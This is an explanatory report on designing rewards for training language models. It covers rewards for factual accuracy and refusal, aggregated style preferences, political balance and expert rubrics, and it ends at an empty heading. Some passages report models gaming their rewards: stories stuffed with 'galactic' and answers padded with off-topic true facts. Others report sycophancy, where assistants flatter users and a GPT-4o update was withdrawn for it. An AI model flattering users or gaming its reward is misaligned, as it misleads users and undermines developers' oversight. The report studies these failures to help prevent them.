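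The model's refusals depended on being told to refuse, though. In a separate test, only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model's score on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Perhaps the model never refused without the instruction during training either, so every answer in the GRPO group earned the same reward and there was no refusal to reinforce. The researchers recommend putting the instruction in the standing prompt that a developer attaches to every conversation. This test does not settle whether a habit of admitting ignorance also carries over to unfamiliar fields.

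The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They propose stating the penalty in the question and expecting one model to adjust, which would let a single procedure cover both cases. They acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a developer still needs a default for questions without one, including those where an error could be dangerous.

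The model could instead state its confidence and let the reader decide whether to trust the answer. This requires calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding only correctness often damages calibration. It added a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 (0.9 squared), while one given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01. This method improved both accuracy and calibration. It suits questions with one answer, but a single confidence figure for an essay with twenty claims doesn't show the reader which ones to doubt.

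### Long answers: precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues checked long answers with VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into separate factual claims, searches the web for evidence on them, and uses a language model to judge whether the results support each one. If $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number supported, the answer's factual precision is $F/T$ and its hallucination rate is $1 - F/T$. Some claims counted as hallucinations may be true ones that the search failed to confirm.

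By this measure, training models to reason had not made them more truthful. Chen and colleagues found that two reasoning models did worse than their ordinary counterparts on all six datasets tested, which included biographies, questions about particular objects, and prompts chosen for being hard to answer accurately. The average hallucination rate was 61.7% for QwQ-32B, against 48.6% for Qwen2.5-32B, and 55.3% for DeepSeek-R1, against 45.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning for reasoning concentrated on mathematics and code and neglected factual accuracy, but they did not test this explanation.

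Using precision as the reward favours answers that make few claims. An answer with three claims, all true, has a precision of 1.0. An answer with twenty claims, eighteen of them true, has a precision of only 0.9, although most readers would learn far more from it. Chen and colleagues saw this effect when they prepared Llama-3.1-8B by sampling ten answers to each prompt and training the model to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

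For reinforcement learning with GRPO they used a broader reward:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, W$$

The extra 1 in the first term prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the score of very short answers. The three-claim answer gets 3/4, or 0.75, and the twenty-claim answer gets 18/21, or 0.86, so the longer answer now scores higher. The second term rewards detail, at a rate set by $\lambda$. In the third term, $W$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This term, weighted by $\mu$, is meant to keep answers helpful and on topic.

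The choice of $\lambda$ sets how many errors the developer will accept for more information. Compare the twenty-claim answer with one that has fifty claims, forty of them true. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, and leaving $W$ aside, the shorter answer wins by 0.89 to 0.82. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the longer one wins very narrowly, despite having ten unsupported claims instead of two. Chen and colleagues trained a model with each of several combinations:

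| Reward used in training | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

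The model trained on precision and detail had the highest precision in the table, but GPT-4o preferred its answers least. It had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term reversed the decline in preference and lowered precision slightly.

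The paper's main result is from the model trained on precision and relevance, without a separate term for detail. This model's precision was 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and it made 23% more supported claims. These are large gains, but VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final measurement. The researchers used a different language model inside VeriScore for each, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk that the policy learned one checker's quirks. They used no human checkers. They cite an estimate of \$4 for a person to verify one long answer, and training sampled four answers to each of about 4,000 prompts, so human checking would have cost roughly \$64,000.

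### How a single error should count

Wang and colleagues tried a stricter reward for long answers, which they trained in the same run as short questions. A long answer earned 1 if a judge model found support for every claim and 0 otherwise. They also applied small penalties to garbled text and to answers with little information.

This makes each extra claim a risk. If every claim has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, a three-claim answer passes 86% of the time and a twenty-claim answer only 36%. The penalty for thin answers was at most 0.2, too small to offset this risk. As one would expect, the policy learned to make fewer claims. On LongFact, the average number of claims in Qwen3-4B's answers fell from 22.6 to 14.7, while the share of answers without an unsupported claim rose from 38% to 73%. On questions about a supplied document, the number of claims halved and the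 share rose from 47.1% to 79.4%. Some of the improvement in long answers came from refusals, which the researchers counted as correct because they contain no claims. On a set of biographies, the trained Qwen3-4B declined to answer about 30% of the questions.

Rewarding answers for having as many claims as the original model's did not solve the problem. The answers grew longer, but accuracy was the lowest of all the versions the researchers tried. Counting claims does not distinguish trivial ones from essential ones.

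Much of the same team returned to the problem a year later. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave each question a rubric listing the points that a good answer must cover and others that would be useful. Two language models drafted the lists, and a third merged them. The coverage score, from 0 to 1, gives up to 0.8 for the required points and counts the optional ones only once all the required ones are present. The best-balanced reward gave 0.5 for an answer with no unsupported statement, up to 0.4 for coverage, and 0.1 if a judge model preferred the answer to the original model's. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four tests:

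| Reward used in training | Answers with no unsupported statement (%) | Coverage score | Factual statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4 | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7 | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3 | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The combined reward improved both support and coverage on two models. Because the reward adds its parts, an answer with one error can still earn credit for what it covers. The policy can therefore learn from the more complete answers even when every answer in a GRPO group contains an error.

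The measured improvement depends on the judge model. On biographies written from a supplied text, the share of fully supported answers rose from 17% to 21% according to one judge and from 12% to 38% according to another. None of the rewards gave Qwen3-4B new knowledge. When it wrote biographies from memory, the share of fully supported answers fell from about 10% before training to at most 1% after training with any of the rewards.

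Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Baidu, found a similar conflict with a different method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. They sampled eight answers to each question from the model before this training, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of the true ones. The reward combined coverage of this checklist with a truthfulness score from a small reward model. On questions about Wikipedia topics, training on truthfulness alone raised precision from 0.435 to 0.724 but cut recall, a measure of how many relevant facts the answer includes, from 0.661 to 0.369. The combined reward raised precision less, to 0.552, but also raised recall slightly, to 0.681. Because the checklist contains only facts the model had already produced, this method teaches the model to state what it knows and does not reward facts missing from all eight samples.

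For training purposes, question answering is more than one task. A question about a date needs a reference answer and a penalty for guessing, while a request for an explanation needs a way to check each claim, a list of what to cover, and a decision about how much one error should lower the reward. The algorithm can stay the same, since Wang and colleagues trained on both kinds of question with one version of GRPO. But the short-answer reward can't be used to score an explanation, because no explanation will match a reference word for word, and the all-or-nothing reward for long answers would give a correct date and a refusal the same credit for accuracy.

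### A general judge with a search engine

A developer who wants one procedure for every task can reasonably reply that a capable judge model with access to search could check facts on any subject, without a separate reward model or new labels for each. Chen and colleagues used one checker on all six of their datasets. Judge models can also be good at recognising errors when they have the facts. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models on facts about its author's life. The best judge models identified the known false statements with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would mean no missed errors and no false alarms. One person's biography is a narrow test, but the result suggests that the main difficulty may be finding the evidence.

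Li and colleagues found that VeriScore used about 33 searches and 334,000 input tokens to check each answer. Sampling four answers to each of 4,000 prompts would therefore take more than half a million searches. Chen and colleagues cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, although this took 32 high-end processors for the checking alone. Baidu's checklist and small reward model needed no searches during training and took about two seconds per answer, compared with eleven for a parallel version of VeriScore, but the team first spent about 20 hours preparing them.

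A search can also fail to find a true fact, especially one that few people have written about. A strict judge will then penalise a correct claim, while a lenient judge that relies on its own memory instead may accept a false one. Wang and colleagues chose the lenient option for LongFact in 2026 because their stored search results were incomplete. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing conclusive, a reward that treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer still favours guessing. Search may not help with calculation errors either. On expert questions, the judge may find the right page but misread it.

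Even with a perfect fact-checker, the developer would still have to decide how to weigh errors against missing information. A student reading about Roman roads may accept two false claims in an answer of twenty to get the eighteen true ones. Someone reading about drug doses would be safer with an answer that makes only three claims and clearly states what the model doesn't know.

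## Style, creative writing and opinion: when good judges disagree

Two careful readers can disagree about which of two eulogies is better without either making a mistake, if one likes plain sentences and the other wants more warmth. They can't both be right if they disagree about a date of death or whether a discharge summary mentions an allergy. A team that treats differences in taste as labelling error will collect more votes to average them out, and may end up with a standard that neither reader holds.

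Judges also disagree about political questions, but there a model should not adapt its answer to the user as it would with style. It should write a eulogy in the style the family likes, but if it changes its account of immigration policy to suit each user's politics, it is telling people what they already believe.

### What a reward model learns from a divided group

Suppose judges compare three eulogies for the same man. A is funny, B is warm and C is formal. Of the judges, 55% rank A above B above C. The other 45% think jokes are out of place at a funeral, and rank B above C above A. If every pair comes up equally often, these are the win rates:

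| Eulogy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (funny) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B (warm) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C (formal) | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

A wins a majority against each of the others, but B has the highest average because it wins every comparison with C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks B first, with a score about 0.53 higher than A's. That difference implies that 63% of judges would pick B over A, but only 45% do.

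Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds in general. Given enough evenly sampled comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average win rate, just as a voting rule called the Borda count ranks candidates. (The proof assumes that the reward model is free to give each answer any score.)

B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of judges rank A last. But the scores don't show that there are two groups, and a policy trained on them will write warm eulogies for everyone, including the majority who would have liked a joke. The order of A and B also depends on C. If the policy had never written a formal eulogy, judges would have compared only A and B, and A would have come first. Judges can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% claimed to rank C above B, their favourite,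 A, would win with an average of 0.55, against 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B.

Comparisons also leave out how much each judge cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, though the information barely inconveniences them. A minority needs it to afford college. The reward model learns to favour answers that leave the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The votes are the same whether the minority cares a great deal or hardly at all, so collecting more votes doesn't help. The team training the model would have to ask people how much the difference matters to them, or record which users are voting.

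### Recognising good writing

Judges agree about some writing, so researchers can test whether reward models share their view. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, from poems to product manuals. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative work fit to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

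A judge that guessed would pick the preferred text half the time. The averages below cover both languages:

| Type of judge | Average accuracy (%) | Best result in one language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 52.7 | 62.6 |
| Three reward models that write out their reasoning first | about 65 | 81.8 |
| Fourteen general language models | 53.9 | 68.7 |

Ying and colleagues report that standard reward models reach 95% on an older benchmark, where the worse answer is often unsafe or wrong, but that most did little better than chance here. They conclude that current methods mostly teach reward models to detect errors. A reward that is close to random is a poor guide for training.

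The advantage of reasoning is less certain than it looks from the 81.8% score. One model achieved that on English texts, but another of the three scored only 50.3% on Chinese. General models that reason before answering did no better than those that don't, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English. One of the four standard models was designed for mathematics, and its English results are identical to those of a much larger model in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error.

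The control for length was also loose. Among English texts, the lengths of the preferred answers varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. Ying and colleagues also dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed, so the benchmark measures taste that judges mostly share and provides little evidence of how a reward model handles the eulogies.

Newer judge models have not solved the problem. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a sample of these pairs. GPT-5.2 chose the preferred text 53% of the time, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on chose it 64% of the time. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57% but barely changed Qwen3-32B's.

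The wording of the question can matter more than the rubric. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small open models through their training. At every stage, the models reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order when asked which text was "better". But when they were asked which was "more creative", every trained version failed this check, and one preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time. A team that used such a judge to reward creativity could reward nonsense instead.

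### Graders that prefer machine writing

A judge model can also have consistent preferences that experts reject. In the Meta paper *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section at a time from high-quality computer-science papers and asked a language model to write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. Depending on which model wrote and which judged, the judge preferred the machine-written section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The machine-written section scored higher every time under rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped design.

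The researchers found that untuned rubrics tended to be long lists of the claims and results a section should convey. Such a list suits a factual explanation, but here it rewarded introductions that retold the whole paper and penalised authors for leaving out details on purpose.

Meta's remedy is to assume that the expert's section is better and have a language model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics, to find versions whose rubrics score the expert's sections above the machine's. The team used 52 sections from 13 papers. On the papers held out for checking, the machine's sections scored an average of 4.2 points higher before the revisions, and the expert's scored 2.8 points higher afterward. The revised rubrics rewarded concision, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

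The team then used GRPO to train a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, against these rubrics, and repeated the method for stories and Wikipedia articles. In the results, 10 is the score of the human originals:

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuations of stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

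These scores come from rubrics learned by the same method, and the model had trained on some of those rubrics, although a different judge model applied them in the final test. The human evidence is 38 blind comparisons by the researchers themselves, who preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) contrasted the 38 comparisons with a September announcement by one of the researchers, Jason Weston, that the team had "solved" AI slop, meaning fluent but poor machine writing.

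The 38 comparisons are reasonable evidence that training improved this model. They don't test whether the expert originals were better than the replacements the judges preferred, because nobody in the study compared the two by hand. It is an assumption that the originals were better, though a plausible one for prize-winning novelists and well-regarded papers.

The method also settles disagreement by having its users decide in advance whose taste counts. A magazine could replace the prize-winners with its own archive and get a different standard. Li and colleagues used nearly the same procedure for all three kinds of writing but learned separate rubrics for each, which shows how tasks can share an algorithm while using different standards.

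Even a reward that captures real preferences can fail if a policy trains on it for long enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on an outside writing test peaked at 58.9, then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

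A reward that scores one story at a time can't detect this kind of sameness. Baldo and colleagues had a language model read a sample of stories every five training steps and describe habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. They then deducted half a point from a story for each such habit. The outside score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Readers who all enjoy a space adventure may not want one every time, so a creative-writing reward needs some check on variety across answers.

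### Telling one reward which style to apply

A team could deal with divided tastes by training a separate reward model for each taste. In the eulogy example, one model would rank A first for the 55% and another would rank B first for the 45%, so everyone would get their favourite. A style that is easy to name can take little data to teach. In OpenAI's early experiments, about 5,000 comparisons were enough for a happy or descriptive tone. But styles can be combined, and five levels each of formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure give 3,125 combinations. No team will collect comparisons for all of them.

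There is still a good case for using one reward for everything, because disagreement misleads a reward model only when the model's input omits what the disagreement depends on. If the prompt says that the family wants humour, a single model can score A highest for that family and B highest for another. The reward becomes $r(x,z,y)$ instead of $r(x,y)$, where $z$ describes the preference to apply. Developers can then train the model on all the comparisons together, and it may handle combinations that weren't in the training data.

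Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested how well existing reward models do this. They started from 1,097 requests involving conversation, writing, reasoning and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For each request, language models wrote four answers that differed widely on the five qualities above. A model then wrote four new prompts, each making a different answer the right one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also had two paraphrases, which should not change the ranking.

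The best of the 24 reward models and judge set-ups chose correctly between two answers 70% of the time. None picked the right answer out of four more than 49% of the time; chance would give 25%. The most accurate standard reward model ranked the four answers identically across all three phrasings only 58% of the time. A much larger judge model, Qwen3-235B, was about as accurate when asked to rank all four at once, but its rankings matched across phrasings only 16% of the time. In training, a reward that unstable would give the same answer different scores because one user wrote "keep it short" and another wrote "be brief".

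Stating the preference seems to help. One standard reward model scored 53.1% on the English part of Ying and colleagues' test, where the prompts didn't describe a preferred style, and 63.5% on the writing part of RMGAP, where they did. The comparison is rough, because RMGAP's answers were designed to differ in style. Language models also wrote its prompts and answers, so real requests might be harder to interpret. But most of the reward models tested were small, and none had special training for this task.

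The reply is therefore right about the design, but current reward models implement it unreliably. A team should test one on pairs where the right choice changes with the stated preference before using it. The team also needs a default, because many users will ask for a eulogy without saying what kind. The Borda winner is a sensible default when most people would accept it. Asking the user, or offering a warm version and a funny one, preserves more of the judges' differing preferences.

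When nobody has recorded what the disagreement depends on, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose using a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They tried it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture, a drop that revealed the hidden conflict.

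The team could then score each answer cautiously, using the low end of its range. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A cautious one did so 13% of the time, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Cautious scoring suits safety, where one group's strong objection should count heavily, but in creative writing it would favour whatever offends nobody.

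### Opinions, flattery and balance

Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The policy writes one answer in favour, one against, and one that presents both cases fairly. Each judge ranks the answer on their own side first, the balanced one second and the opposing one last. If 55% of the judges favour a rise, the average win rates against the other two answers are 0.55 for the answer in favour, 0.50 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the answer against.

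Averaging opposed opinions does not by itself produce a balanced answer. The balanced answer gets 0.50 however the judges divide, because each side votes for it only against the opposing answer. The majority's answer therefore comes first, and a new group of contractors could reverse the model's politics. The balanced answer can win if enough judges rank it first, but that depends on whom the team recruits and what it tells them.

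When the judge is also the user, the model can learn to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found that five leading assistants all did this. For example, the assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it. In existing preference data, answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

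In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. A thumbs-up from the person who asked for a poem is close to what a developer wants to measure, but a thumbs-up for a political argument may only show that the user already agreed.

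This is why the best remedy for disagreement about style can make answers on matters of opinion worse. A reward model that uses a user's politics to predict what that user will like rewards sycophancy. Separate reward models for left-wing and right-wing users would too.

Information about the judges is still useful, as long as the team uses it to examine the data. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their backgrounds and stated preferences. With such records, a team can tell whether a 55–45 split is random noise or a division between political groups, which would otherwise look the same in the training data. It can also check whether an answer that wins overall loses badly in one group.

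A developer can instead make even-handedness the target. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing political positions, such as asking for an argument for each party's healthcare policy. A judge model then checks whether the tested model answers both prompts equally thoroughly and willingly. Nobody has to decide which party is right. But two equally thin answers could pass as even-handed, and the judge model may itself be politically biased.

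Developers also have to decide which questions deserve balance. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends on values, but also on facts, such as what happened to employment after earlier increases. If developers reward balance across the whole answer, the model could learn to give a weak finding as much space as a well-supported one. They need to check the factual claims as they would in any other factual answer, and reward balance only on the judgments that the facts don't settle.

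One general reward model could apply all these standards if it can follow such instructions reliably. However, the developer would have to write the rule for disputed questions rather than leave it to each user's preferences. A user's stated politics could reasonably change an answer's examples or how much background it explains, but should not change which objections it mentions. A team can test for this by sending the same question from a self-described conservative and a self-described socialist and comparing the objections in the replies.

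## Collecting judgements on expert content: who judges, and in what form

Expert content is material whose quality people cannot judge reliably without training in the field. A preference between two answers about a drug dose can be mistaken, unlike a preference between two eulogies. People without this training can still see whether an answer is clear, polite and thorough, and they tend to choose on those grounds, as they do with obscure facts.

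### What lay judges miss

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from an online health service. Four physicians rated the answers and had doubts about the accuracy of 44%. About 100 members of the public then read a mixture of answers from GPT-3 and doctors without knowing who had written which. They called 95% of GPT-3's accurate answers valid, 87% of its doubtful ones, and 81% of the doctors'.

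The difference between the doubtful answers and the doctors' could be due to chance, but participants clearly did not rate the doubtful answers lower. They also found the doctors' answers, some of which were abrupt and carelessly typed, harder to understand. Newer models make fewer medical mistakes than GPT-3, but they also write better, so a lay reader may find the remaining mistakes even harder to spot.

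In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer. The researchers did not match the advice for length or complexity, and they note that lawyers often hedge and present both sides. Hedging may be the most expert part of the advice, and a reward model trained on lay preferences could teach a policy to leave it out.

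Neither experiment measured how closely lay and expert judges agree when they answer the same question. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, using 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. They used weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.58 between experts in communication and 0.60 between the experts and a language model, while crowdworkers agreed less with the experts. Most people would say they can recognise sympathy, so the gap between lay and expert judges may well be wider in tax law or oncology.

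### How far experts agree with one another

Experts disagree too, which limits how much hiring them helps. The best evidence comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians, and a judge model marks whether an answer meets each criterion. To check its marking, physicians graded many of the same answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would have agreed about 65% of the time.

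Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so careless individuals were not the main cause. Physicians did not disagree more when medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, although it explained only about 3% of the variation. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions, describes typical borderline answers as broadly plausible but vague about matters such as when to seek emergency care.

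These splits are a reason to give experts the full context and collect several opinions on borderline answers, rather than to replace experts with lay judges, who can miss errors that experts would agree on.

### Assigning judges by specialism

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, sorted prompts by type before assigning judges. Their Nvidia dataset has 40,476 comparisons, of which 4,918 concern science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 8,857 concern computer code and 8,063 are in languages other than English. Judges of science needed a degree in a relevant subject, judges of code needed work experience as software engineers, and judges of other languages had to be fluent. Under their instructions, judges of code also considered whether the program had enough comments and followed established style. Three to five people judged each pair and gave a short written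 reason. They could search the web but not consult a language model.

The team reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, far above the figures for empathy, but calculated it after filtering the judgements. For each pair of answers, it kept the three judgements that agreed most, and it discarded the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose five judges score a pair 3, 2, 2, −1 and −3, where 3 means the second answer is much better and −3 means the first is. The filter keeps 3, 2 and 2. If the judge who gave −3 was the only one to notice a fatal error in the second answer, the filter has removed the most valuable judgement.

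HelpSteer3-Preference is a good model of how to organise specialist judges, but it doesn't show how much they improved the data. The science comparisons were no more consistent than the general ones, and the team did not have generalists judge the same science pairs.

### Comparing documents or marking them against a rubric

An expert who compares two answers can take anything into account, but the label doesn't record what mattered. A rubric does record this, but it covers only the points its author anticipated. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both forms with 51 lawyers, whose median experience was ten years. The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and resembled work at large commercial firms, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task.

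To test the two forms fairly, the researchers needed documents whose quality they knew without relying on either form. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the documents under instructions that set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". It wrote 50 versions at each level for every task. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, switching forms for the next task.

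| | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Median time per judgement (minutes) | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Higher-level document came out ahead (%) | 66.9 | 54.2 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the pooled judgements put the three levels in the intended order on every task. The preferences come close because pooling cancels many individual mistakes. Judges compared each pair of levels about 17 times on each task. If each comparison is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling helps the rubrics much less because most criteria did not separate the levels. When the researchers compared marks on a single criterion for documents of different levels, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

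However, the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a judge who always picked the longer document would have done far better than the lawyers. To test the effect of length, the researchers had Claude write new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs, and the excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

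If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original lead over chance was associated with length, and they would win about 57% of comparisons with documents of equal length. Some of the effect of length may reflect real quality, since a longer memo can cover more exceptions, and the new versions may have been better as well as longer. Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it is unclear which form of judgement would do better on documents of equal length.

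Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience picked the higher-level document only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The researchers know each document's level only from the instructions Claude received. The most senior lawyers may have judged less carefully, or they may have valued things that the six instructions left out.

Comparisons are still clearly faster, which helps a team with limited expert time. They suit work such as a persuasive brief, where lawyers can recognise quality more easily than they can itemise it. A rubric suits content that must include particular points, because it shows which ones an answer omitted.

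### Turning a rubric into a reward

JudgmentBench tested ways of judging but did not test ways of training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on rubrics, but language models wrote them. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, GPT-4o read the prompt and a reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The team weighted these labels 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and counted a pitfall as met if the answer avoided it. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini checked every answer against the criteria. The weighted share of criteria met was the reward, which GRPO used to update the policy.

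One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that applies the formula correctly but recommends the full 780 meets one essential and one important criterion, and earns 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. Another answer recommends 150 and explains the danger but shows no calculation. It meets one essential and one important criterion and avoids the pitfall, so it earns 2.6/5.3, or 0.49.

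The safer answer scores only slightly higher. If a lenient judge model also gave the first answer credit for showing its working (0.7) and for describing the acidosis as severe (0.3), it would earn 0.51 and training would favour the dangerous dose. A team could prevent this by giving no reward to any answer that fails a safety criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. The best rubric method raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with training on 1–10 scores given without a rubric. One generic rubric for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for individual prompts because it missed what each question required. This is direct evidence for tuning the criteria while keeping the algorithm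 the same.

HealthBench's criteria made it possible to compare model-written rubrics with physicians' own. The team trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge model's score, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge model's score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
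| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

The model's rubrics worked about as well as the physicians', but only when the model had a reference answer to work from. This suggests that experts can contribute by writing or approving good answers, from which a model can write the criteria, but not that training can do without experts. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gains may reflect its biases as a judge. Because none of the runs used a reward model fitted to human preferences, the experiment can't show whether preferences or rubrics make the better reward.

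A reference answer may also be too thin to support a rubric. In one of the team's science examples, it is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The model o3-mini wrote seven criteria for this question, and the sentence directly supports only one of them. Another requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a nonexistent word that o3-mini copied from the question. The intended word was presumably "emulsifiers", and a chemist would probably have noticed the error.

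### What expert judgements cost

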